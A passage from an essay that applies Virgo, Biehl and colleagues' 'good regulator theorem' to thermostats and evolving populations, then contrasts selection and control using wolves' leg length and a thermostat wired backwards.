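Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, show how a description can depend partly on an observer and still have factual content. They treat an agent and its environment as one system whose state changes according to a fixed rule. The observer chooses a "good set" of states, G. For a thermostat, G might contain every state in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is then a good regulator if there is a set of states R that

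- contains at least one state,
- lies entirely within G, and
- is closed, so that the rule always leads from a state in R to another state in R.

The thermostat doesn't determine G, and an observer with different purposes could choose another range. But once somebody has chosen G, whether a suitable R exists is a fact about the system.

The same test separates two of the populations discussed earlier. Suppose the observer chooses G to be all states in which the average of some trait is between 10 and 12. If the optimum is fixed at 11 and the population follows Lande's equation, an average that starts in this range will never leave it, so the population is a good regulator. Now suppose that the optimum always stays the same distance above the average, as in the example of body size. The average then keeps rising and eventually leaves the range, wherever it started. A wider range would only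 delay this, so no observer could find a finite range within which the population keeps its average. (Both examples leave out drift. Virgo and colleagues work with systems that have no randomness, and say it isn't obvious how to extend their result to those that do.)

They also prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as new signals arrive. A population that passed the test would therefore have a "map" in this very weak sense. But the model may be trivial, and attributing beliefs to a population doesn't mean it uses them to compare options.

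Selection and control also respond differently to changed conditions. The co-author who endorsed the two-analyses view suggested that a selector given an unfamiliar input will still pick something that scores well, while a controller may stop working. A thermostat wired backwards cools a room that needs heating, so each correction makes the error worse. Wolves' leg length has no such fixed connection to the weather. If deep snow makes short legs an advantage, short-legged wolves will raise more cubs and average leg length will start to fall, provided that the population survives and has enough heritable variation.

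A population does rely on one built-in connection, the resemblance between offspring and their parents. If long-legged wolves tended to have short-legged cubs, selection for long legs would shorten the next generation's legs, and the population would behave like the thermostat with its wires swapped. But this resemblance lets selection change any heritable trait in either direction, whereas the thermostat's wiring only keeps a room warm.

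The co-author had little confidence in the general rule, because a controller might cope with a very wide range of conditions without searching. The rule therefore can't serve as a definition. In the thermostat and wolf examples, though, an experimenter could observe the difference by swapping the wires or changing the conditions.
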